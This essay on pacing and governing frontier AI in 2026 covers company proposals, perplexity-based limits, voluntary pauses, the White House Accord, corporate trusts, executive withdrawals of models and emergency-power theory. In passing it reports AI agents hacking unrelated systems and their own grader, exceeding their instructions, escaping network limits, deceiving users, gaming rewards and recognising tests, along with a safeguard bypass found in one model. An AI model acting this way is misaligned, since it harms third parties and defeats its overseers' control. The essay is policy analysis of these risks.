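In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei explains that two developments changed his mind about speed. The first was that AI had begun to do much of the work of building its successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. According to a University of Cambridge paper described in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026), the share of Anthropic's in-house AI research that its models completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% in the five months to August. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to hack the program that graded their work. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar flaws could take over much of the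 internet.

His September plan had three steps. Each frontier company would first admit embedded evaluators, so that outsiders could verify any later promise. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone could verify it. Anthropic took the first step alone, but the second requires other companies, and even willing companies would need the government's help because American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to hold back products.

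By 30 November Amodei had turned the plan into an outline for legislation that would bind only frontier developers. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* set out its five principles:

1. Developers assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or start using one internally, as well as when they release it, and they disclose serious incidents.
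2. Government agencies or licensed third parties test the models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, national security and loss of human control. Regulators can block a release, a training run or internal use.
3. Every frontier developer admits embedded evaluators, as some banks admit supervisors.
4. After training a much more capable model, a developer waits 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one, except for safety work. A qualified agency can extend the wait.
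5. An agency can stop developers from training or deploying models that pass a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety.

Amodei would let American states pass stricter rules and would keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. He also wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", since one reckless company could endanger everyone. Until 2026, Anthropic mostly supported laws that required companies to publish information. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that in June Anthropic began asking for binding audits and a government power to block models. So the best-known advocate of company leadership wants it to lead to an outside supervisor that can inspect companies and order them to stop.

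Until then, Anthropic is trying out parts of the scheme, which Amodei calls experiments rather than permanent commitments. Its waiting period lasts 14 days, between a sixth and a quarter of what he wants the law to require. The legal wait would last half to four-fifths of METR's doubling time for AI time horizons, while Anthropic's wait lasts about an eighth, which gives people little time to study an unfamiliar system.

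Mowshowitz supports the principles but doubts that the paperwork would restrain a company that wanted to evade it. He points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for California's SB 53 that is separate from its better-known safety policy. A regulator enforcing such a law would be checking a document the company wrote for that purpose.

### Limits measured by perplexity

OpenAI published its own proposal at the end of November. It called for limits on how far AI may surpass people, to be loosened as safety methods improve, and for developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained the yardstick in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

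In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers train a language model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Its average loss on text it has not seen is its log-perplexity, and raising *e* to that number gives its perplexity. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower values of either measure mean better prediction.

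According to Pachocki, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation, GPT-4 scored about 0.91 and could reason step by step, and a model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability the models gave the right token rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%. Pachocki expects further leaps in ability between 0.70 and 0.68, where that probability would reach about 50%, but he does not know what the new abilities will be. He wants developers to agree on a first limit and not to cross it until they reach a specified safety milestone. His example is finding a replacement for monitoring a model by reading its written reasoning, a method he expects to work less well as models improve.

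Perplexity is an attractive measure partly because researchers have tracked it since before GPT-2, whereas ordinary benchmarks become useless once models answer every question correctly. It also reflects progress in pretraining whether people or AI systems did the research.

Pachocki listed several weaknesses himself. Laboratories test on different text, and the figures he published come from OpenAI's internal code, which its rivals cannot use. Perplexity also doesn't measure gains from training after pretraining. And no text is perfectly predictable, so the loss has an unknown floor. A fall from 0.80 to 0.70 would remove half of the avoidable error if the floor were 0.60, but a fifth if it were 0.30. Limits spaced evenly by loss might therefore allow improvements of very different sizes.

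Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief scientist, replied on 4 December by publishing the pretraining losses of successive Claude models. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, he praised OpenAI's openness but argued that large-scale reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks, can greatly improve a model without changing its pretraining loss. He compared OpenAI's losses with Anthropic's index of combined benchmark results.

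| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Three versions of Claude Sonnet also had almost the same loss, though their index scores rose from 130 to 140.

Pachocki had conceded that perplexity misses such gains, and OpenAI proposed to use it alongside other evaluations. Kaplan's more damaging objection was that developers who could not improve pretraining would rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach an agent to pursue its score by any available means. Both companies had named their reinforcement learning environments as one source of the summer's hacking incidents. Anthropic's automated tests also found less misbehaviour in its larger pretrained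 models, with scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. A cap on pretraining might therefore hold back the better-behaved systems, though Kaplan warned that the comparison is uncertain because models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them.

Kaplan partly agreed with OpenAI about monitoring, accepting that models with better pretraining can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. But he thought stronger monitoring models could still catch specific misconduct, such as tampering with a test. He wanted to replace a single number with benchmarks of finished models, direct tests of whether they can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI is speeding up research, embedded auditors, and a delay before a new model helps to build its successor.

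He also disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 computing operations, the number California's SB 53 uses to define a frontier model. The law still covers a developer that has trained even one larger model, but within about a year of the governor's signature, its computing threshold was missing many of the models it was meant to cover. Perplexity would at least reflect gains in pretraining efficiency, which a computing threshold does not capture.

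Neither company has supplied the numbers its proposal would need to be binding. Amodei named no capability thresholds, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki set no first limit and no date.

### How companies have kept earlier promises

Sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024, including to test models before release and to protect model weights, the learned parameters needed to copy a model. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues turned the commitments into a detailed rubric and scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, and the average was just over half. The average for protecting weights was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

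A zero here means the researchers found no public evidence, so a company with excellent but secret security would get the same mark as one with none. Still, the public has little reason to rely on a promise if nobody outside the company can see whether it was kept.

Lily Stelling and colleagues looked instead at the quality of companies' promises. Their *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 developers' safety policies against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ran from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every point would have reached 52%. Hardly any company set a numerical limit on the risk it would tolerate or said when it would stop development. Karnofsky would expect low scores, since he regards these policies as first drafts. The 52% gives some support to his optimism, because companies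 could improve a great deal just by borrowing from each other.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a pause in AI development in 2023, asks outside experts to grade companies on conduct as well as policy. In the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five companies a D or slightly worse. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophe from AI that escapes human control. The institute is an advocate, and a panel's letter grades are less exact than a rubric, but the index's ranking of the leading companies broadly agrees with other assessments.

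Companies can also weaken their commitments when they revise their policies. In April 2025, OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework, the policy that governs its most dangerous capabilities. The new version lets OpenAI relax its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly and judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 committed it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models. Anthropic dropped that unconditional pledge in February 2026, arguing that if a careful company stopped alone, AI development might be left to careless ones.

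In *claude 3 5 sonnet*, a 2024 post on Anthropic's model releases, the writer recalls that Amodei had given Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, the impression that Anthropic would not meaningfully advance the frontier by launching a model. Anthropic never made this a firm public commitment, and it now competes to build the most capable models.

These changes show the Race to the Top running in reverse. A company that watches its rivals for better practices to copy also sees which of its own practices put it at a disadvantage. Karnofsky's measure, how often a company revises its policy, does not distinguish revisions that strengthen the policy from those that weaken it. It would be more useful to ask whether a revision leaves the company with more duties or fewer, and whether anyone outside the company agreed to it.

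Another difficulty is that each company decides when its own rules apply. In November 2026 METR published an investigation of research inside Anthropic, based on sensitive internal data and staff interviews that the company provided. METR estimated that AI capabilities there had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding period, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" of research. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read the report and the policy together and thought Anthropic had already crossed that threshold.

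In Anthropic's response, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said the company would publish its own analysis of where it stood against its policy. He also defended heavy redactions, saying the missing passages were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster.

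### The pauses of 2026

The best evidence for the companies' case is that OpenAI and Anthropic interrupted work on their most capable models several times after the summer's hacking incidents, although no statute required it.

| When | Company | What it held back | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Some frontier training, for two weeks | Its models broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test |
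| Summer | Anthropic | Training of unreleased models, for several weeks | Two incidents, including unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5 in a British government test |
| September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Agents exceeded their instructions, and one reached a public chatbot through a gap in its internet restrictions |
| September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results on safety tests |
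| November to January | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | Time to improve security and alignment |

OpenAI responded faster than any legislature could have. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also moved resources into safety work during its August pause. It then installed monitoring that alerts staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour and pauses the work automatically if they cannot resolve the alert in that time, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026).

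Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra cost OpenAI more, since it had planned to release the model in October. The model was better at finishing long tasks, but it deceived users about its actions more than its predecessor had. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI would probably have released it if that standard were only for show.

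Most of these decisions followed an accident or a bad test result, though Anthropic says no incident prompted its November delay. None was based on a published rule for when to stop and for how long. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, told Nolan that the industry needs predictable and verifiable pacing instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down". More than 1,100 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta seemed to agree. They had signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow development.

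The pauses were also short given how fast the work was moving. Smaller projects at Anthropic continued, but even if it had halted all its research for six weeks, the other 46 weeks of the year would have brought about 21 months' progress at the old rate, based on METR's central estimate that the pace had doubled. At the bottom of METR's range, they would have brought nearly 14 months' progress. Both companies also kept releasing frontier models, and Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in the same month that it announced the delay. *Страх от загуба на контрол* reports that Anthropic had just listed its shares on Nasdaq, after repeatedly warning investors that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests.

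OpenAI complains that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards, and that its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. These problems make voluntary restraint fragile, because each company can see a rival's new product but has to take the rival's caution on trust.

### The White House Accord

The companies' first common answer to this problem was a one-page agreement. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which "super intelligence" is simply Trump's preferred name for AI. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes four layers of control that each company undertakes to build:

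- internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment, covering cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and unintended hacking by the models;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and sees that staff fix any problems;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls;
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

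The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The design sensibly borrows from banking and accounting, where one team runs a process, another checks it and an outsider checks both. This gives a problem that an engineer would prefer to ignore several chances to reach a director.

But every layer of oversight ends inside the company. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* notes that the accord is not legally enforceable. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it names no common auditor or testing method, so each signatory can choose its own outside auditor and decide what counts as a pass. Bovens's definition of accountability requires a forum that can impose consequences, and here the final forum is a committee of the company's own directors. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting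 but did not sign.

Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and said that the companies would be "policing each other", according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). Rivals have a motive to expose each other's failures, but they lack access to each other's laboratories, and each has failures of its own that it doesn't want exposed. Five of the six companies had also made the 2023 White House commitments that Wang and colleagues scored. The accord is more specific than those commitments about who should check what, and its text leaves open turning the layers into law.

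### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

An accord leaves a company's owners in charge. A few founders have tried something more ambitious, placing the owners under trustees who have power over the board but no financial stake in the company.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors may legally weigh a public purpose against profit. In 2023 it described a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold a special class of stock that lets them elect directors. The trust was to elect more of the board in stages, until it chose a majority. In 2024 the trust picked its first director, Jay Kreps, who co-founded the software company Confluent, and a year later it added Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix.

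Anthropic's filing to go public, dated 26 October 2026, kept this arrangement and added another. Fortune reports that the trust elects a majority of the board, while a single share, held by the seven co-founders through their own company, carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. Public shareholders get almost no control. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and they can do so without losing that vote. Their control ends only after the holding company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days.

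This protects Anthropic from investors who might want it to move faster, but the trustees cannot themselves cancel a training run or a release. If they thought one reckless, they would have to persuade the directors to stop it, or replace them with directors who would overrule or dismiss the chief executive. That might take weeks, and the trustees would need to hear of the danger in time. The directors they have chosen are experienced executives who could overrule or dismiss a chief executive, but the trust has never had such a dispute in public.

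Under the 2023 design, the trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, an arrangement Dahl distrusted in guardians. The company and some large, long-standing shareholders can sue to enforce the trust's terms, but the public, for whose benefit it exists, cannot. The trust's power has no end date, though its terms can be amended. The 2023 version let a large enough majority of shareholders do this without the trustees' consent. If shareholders still have a say in amendments, the founders now hold more than half of the votes.

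### OpenAI's nonprofit board

OpenAI has already tested trustees of this kind. Its founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015, and when it created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, the nonprofit's board kept control, with a duty to humanity rather than to investors. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

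OpenAI's board had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but the dismissal lasted only five days. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire them, and many employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The directors said little about their reasons, so they won few allies. Altman returned, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. A law firm's review in 2024 found that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It also found that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products.

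This makes the episode a poor test of whether trustees would stop a dangerous model, but a good test of what their power depends on. A board that dismisses one person cannot easily dismiss a whole workforce that would rather follow him elsewhere, taking the knowledge that makes the company worth controlling. Trustees who acted on a clear danger and could show staff the evidence might do better.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a new structure that would have ended its nonprofit's control of the business. Former employees and others objected, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities there, examined the plan. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in charge. That October it completed a restructuring that turned the business into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, took about 26% of the shares, slightly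 less than Microsoft, but kept the right to appoint and remove the corporation's directors.

On paper, the foundation can stop more than Anthropic's trust can. Its Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release without first changing the board. In return for not opposing the deal, Delaware's attorney general also required the corporation's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding questions of safety and security. The foundation's weak point is its independence, because almost the same people sat on both boards when the new structure began. The main exception was the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who attends the corporation's board as an observer.

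The committee has not yet had to defy a determined chief executive in public. If it did, it would face the same staff and investors who defeated the board in 2023, with far more money at stake. This time it could at least appeal to two elected state officials who have legal powers over the charity and whose scrutiny in 2025 helped keep the nonprofit in control.

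## The executive branch as steward

The attorneys general of California and Delaware could influence OpenAI's restructuring because they held legal powers that rival companies and trustees lacked. A national executive has many more such powers and can use them on every company in its territory at once. An order that slowed all developers would leave their relative positions roughly unchanged, which would remove the main weakness of pauses that companies adopt on their own.

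Officials can also act quickly. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, and three days later the US Commerce Department forced the company to switch them off. Alexander Hamilton made a similar argument for a single president in 1788, listing "decision, activity, secrecy, and despatch" among the strengths of having one person in charge. Intelligence agencies know things about foreign hackers and government networks that no company knows. Voters can dismiss a president, so an executive's authority is delegated, at least in principle.

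The American government took four main steps in 2026, each on a different legal footing.

| Step | Legal basis | Standard | What the public could read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June: early access to new models | The president's general authority; no particular statute | A classified test of hacking ability | The order, but not the detailed framework that followed |
| 12 June: withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export control rules | None stated | The letter, after Bloomberg obtained it |
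| 26 June: limited release of GPT-5.6 | None; officials made a request | None stated | OpenAI's own account |
| 4 October: Super Intelligence Force | The president's authority over his own officials | None; it coordinates and advises | Trump's announcement and press reports of its charter |

### A voluntary scheme and a forced withdrawal

Trump began with an executive order to federal officials, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). In it, he told the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, to decide which models were good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers could then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) reports that an earlier draft asked for up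 to 90 days, and that Trump withdrew it on 21 May because he feared it would handicap American companies against Chinese ones.

The order expressly ruled out any reading that would create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". According to Just Security, a website on law and national security, Trump could not lawfully have imposed one anyway because he had invoked no statute that allowed it, and courts would quickly have blocked the attempt.

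Ten days later the Commerce Department relied on a statute that Congress had written for a different purpose. Export control law lets the department's Bureau of Industry and Security tell a single company, by confidential letter, that it now needs a licence to export a particular item. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation. Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, an analysis on the legal website Lawfare, that the bureau had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model.

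The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. It barred all foreign nationals from using the two models, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. The company reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality that quickly, so it cut off everyone.

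The two sides disagreed about how serious the danger was. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies its computing power, had found a way around the safeguards meant to stop Fable 5 from helping hackers. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said that this could make a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or pull the model. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that it had seen only a narrow technique that turned up a few minor, already known software flaws. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process that Congress had set out in law.

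Anthropic later published its tests in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). In one case from Amazon's report, Fable 5 had written code that showed how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight succeeded. The company had an obvious interest in this result, but more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter. The government never published its evidence, so outsiders can examine only one side's case in detail. If Anthropic's tests are right, the withdrawal did little for security. The withdrawal also showed a limit of executive power, since no American official could have switched off Kimi K2.7.

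### Whether using a model is an export

The legal basis was also weak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the rules that Commerce cited. One covers military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but Commerce's letter applied to foreigners of every nationality and did not explain what military use the department feared. Another lets agencies place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

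Neither rule settles whether a person who uses a model over the internet has received an export. American law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. But a user of Fable 5 gets answers without seeing the model's weights or source code. The bureau has traditionally classed cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and in 2016 it decided that potential access to technology alone is not a release.

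Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy many of a model's abilities through distillation, which means sending the model huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. The essay finds this unconvincing because the export rules on releases to foreigners exempt software in the form that computers run, even though a skilled engineer can, with much effort, work out the source code from it. Rozenshtein thought the government's authority was at least plausible, especially over the weights or over particular dangerous answers. But the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that its members did not think existing law covered it.

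A company challenged the directive in court on 23 June, and the government lifted its controls a week later. Courts seldom decide novel questions that fast, so officials can use a legally doubtful power for a few weeks, get most of what they want and drop it before a judge rules.

The government gained a lot from the controls. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026). DW reports that he lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after the company agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity, and that he warned the department could reimpose them. Anthropic also trained a filter that blocks more than 99% of attempts to use the technique Amazon found, though the filter also refuses harmless coding requests more often. The company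 promised the government early access to its models, staff to help test them and a share of its computing power. This went well beyond what the order of 2 June had asked companies to volunteer.

### Licensing in practice

OpenAI had planned an open launch of its GPT-5.6 models for 26 June. At the government's request, it released them only to a small group of partners, whose names it shared with officials. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this should not become the "long-term default", but that it was the strongest path to a wider release within weeks. Officials approved the wider launch on 8 July, without having issued an order that OpenAI or anyone else could appeal.

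*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), another Lawfare analysis, calls the result a de facto licensing system. Adam Conner, who works at a liberal think tank, explains his reasoning more fully in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argues that no single step amounted to licensing, but that together the steps let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who may use it early and when the public may use it. OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, so nobody had to threaten it.

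OpenAI's explanation supports Conner, even if the company was free to refuse and had its own reasons to stay on good terms with the White House. A company that complies because that is the quickest way to market is treating the government's agreement as a condition of release. Trump's opponents are not the only ones to make this complaint. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, says that its writer called the June order an involuntary preapproval regime when Trump signed it, and that the events of that month proved the point.

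An ordinary licensing system tells applicants what they must show, how long a decision will take and how to appeal. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that officials should review powerful models before release, but distinguishes a governance process, which has published thresholds and deadlines, from discretion, which depends on relationships and often on politics. She points out that the government has long published how strong encryption, or how fast a processor, must be for export rules to apply, while keeping its assessment methods secret. The NSA could publish the level of hacking ability that triggers a review without publishing the test.

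Officials finished the framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that it was still unpublished. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained 132 pages of records, which revealed very little, according to the AI critic Gary Marcus in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that in early November the administration declined to hand over key documents, despite an agreement it had made in September. Conner's open questions include which models the framework covers and whether a developer in the scheme may still share a model with a foreign government.

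Secrecy makes abuse easier to commit and harder to prove. Conner imagines an administration that secretly gives the Republican National Committee early access to a new model but refuses it to the Democrats, or holds back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family has invested. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, has a similar worry about later administrations, because any official who can block a company's revenue can extract concessions.

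These cases are hypothetical, but the government had been in a dispute with Anthropic for months before the withdrawal. In March the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label it usually keeps for foreign adversaries, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the June order as proof that he had been right to throw the company out. But a senior White House official told Politico, the Atlantic Council notes, that the government turned to export controls only after pleading with Anthropic for hours to cooperate. Both accounts could be true. Under Bovens's definition of accountability, officials would have had to explain themselves to a body that could decide between the two accounts.

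### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. It will consult AI companies, consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure, according to *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune. The force's other leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office, and it answers to Trump and the White House chief of staff.

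Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI* describes a charter that gives the force 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend a role for the government. If the 120 days began with the announcement, the report is due at the start of February 2027. The force will also review how companies report hacks and other incidents, and suggest ways to improve the response under "existing authorities". That means it has no new powers, and any official who wants to stop a model will still have to rely on laws such as the export rules.

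The force met the companies that signed the White House Accord on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by the end of January. The government thus added deadlines that the accord had lacked, but no penalty for missing them.

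Clayton's instructions give him competing aims. He told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high" and that being first would help the country deal with the dangers, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). He could be right about foreign adversaries. But an official whose main task is to keep American companies ahead has a reason to avoid slowing them, much as the companies do.

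Executive stewardship also needs people who can evaluate AI models. The Commerce Department's testing centre has no permanent director and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press story on HeadTopics, reports that the centre has stopped publishing its research and that officials recently asked its staff to report informally to the White House. Some people think reporting to the White House will bring the centre more attention and money. Critics fear that political staff will soften its findings, and outsiders would not notice because the centre no longer publishes them.

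### Emergency power from Rome to Rossiter

The Romans had a formal way to give one person extraordinary power. When an invasion or revolt threatened, the Senate could ask one of the two consuls, the republic's chief magistrates, to name a dictator. The dictator commanded the other magistrates for a particular task and had to resign when he finished it or after six months, whichever came first. In the Romans' favourite story of a dictator, Cincinnatus left his plough in 458 BC, defeated the enemy and went home after about two weeks. The system relied on separating the body that recognised the emergency, the consul who chose the dictator and the man who held the power. It broke down when Sulla in 82 BC, and later Julius Caesar, took the office without the time limit.

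Machiavelli admired the Roman office and thought every republic needed something like it, because ordinary procedures are slow. He argued that a republic without a lawful way to act fast must either keep its laws and be ruined, or break them to survive. Breaking them may do good at the time, but it sets a precedent that people will later use for bad ends. The June withdrawal fits this worry. Congress had provided no procedure for halting a dangerous model, so officials stretched export law to do it, and any later administration can now do the same for worse reasons.

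The modern debate grew out of the Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy between the world wars. Article 48 of its constitution let the president rule by decree when public order was in danger. In 1921 the jurist Carl Schmitt, who later joined the Nazi party, distinguished between a dictator who suspends the constitution to save it and one who uses the crisis to replace it. German presidents invoked Article 48 more than 250 times, to set economic policy as well as to respond to riots, and Hitler's government used it in 1933 to abolish civil liberties.

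Clinton Rossiter, a political scientist at Cornell, studied Rome, Weimar, France, Britain and the United States in *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948). He concluded that democracies cannot do without emergency government, since procedures designed for peacetime are too slow for war or economic collapse. He believed they could survive it if they met eleven conditions. Among other things, the leader who will hold the power must not be the one who decides that an emergency exists or has ended. When the government takes up the powers, it must also provide for their end. It must act within the law, go no further than the crisis requires, answer for its actions afterwards, and then return things as nearly as possible to how they were.

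The government's conduct in June 2026 would have failed several of these conditions. The same department identified the danger, chose the remedy and judged when the danger had passed. The withdrawal ended after 19 days, but neither the letter nor the June order had an end date. Things also did not go back to how they were, because Anthropic came out with new obligations to the government.

Trump never declared an emergency over AI, so his defenders could say that Rossiter's conditions do not apply. For Rossiter, that would be worse, because an undeclared emergency has no formal end. Rossiter also relied heavily on leaders to respect his conditions, and Weimar had shown that written limits can do little when a leader wants to ignore them.

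### Ackerman's escalator

Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, proposed a limit on emergency powers that would not depend on the leader's goodwill. In "The Emergency Constitution" (2004), written after the attacks of 11 September 2001, he called it a supermajoritarian escalator. The president could act alone only until Congress had time to meet and vote, a week or two at most. A simple majority could then continue the powers for two or three months. After that they would lapse every two months unless Congress renewed them by a growing majority, first 60%, then 70%, then 80% for every renewal after that.

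The president's own party can often supply a simple majority, and its members may find it hard to vote against their leader in a crisis. But as the threshold rises, a smaller minority can end the powers by voting no or staying away, so the powers last only while almost everyone still thinks they are needed. South Africa's constitution has a milder version of this rule, which requires 60% for every extension of a state of emergency after the first.

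Suppose Congress had applied the escalator to the early-access scheme that Trump created on 2 June, with two weeks of unilateral action and two months for every later stage. Republicans held 53 of the 100 Senate seats in 2026. From January 2027 they will have 44, by the count of Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. If everyone voted and every Republican supported the president, he would have needed these votes:

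| Period covered | Share needed | Senate votes | House votes | Democratic senators needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 16 June 2026 | No vote | | | |
| To 16 August | Simple majority | 51 | 218 | 0 |
| To 16 October | 60% | 60 | 261 | 7 |
| To 16 December | 70% | 70 | 305 | 17 |
| To 16 February 2027 | 80% | 80 | 348 | 27 |
| Each two months after that | 80% | 80 | 348 | 36 |

The scheme would have passed its first vote on party lines. In mid-August, about two weeks after officials finished the framework, Trump would have needed seven Democrats to renew it. Several senators wrote to the administration asking about the framework, and with a vote coming up they could have refused to renew the scheme until they had read it. By February he would need 36 of the 56 Democratic senators and at least 175 of their colleagues in the House. Publishing the rules would probably have been the easiest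 way to win those votes.

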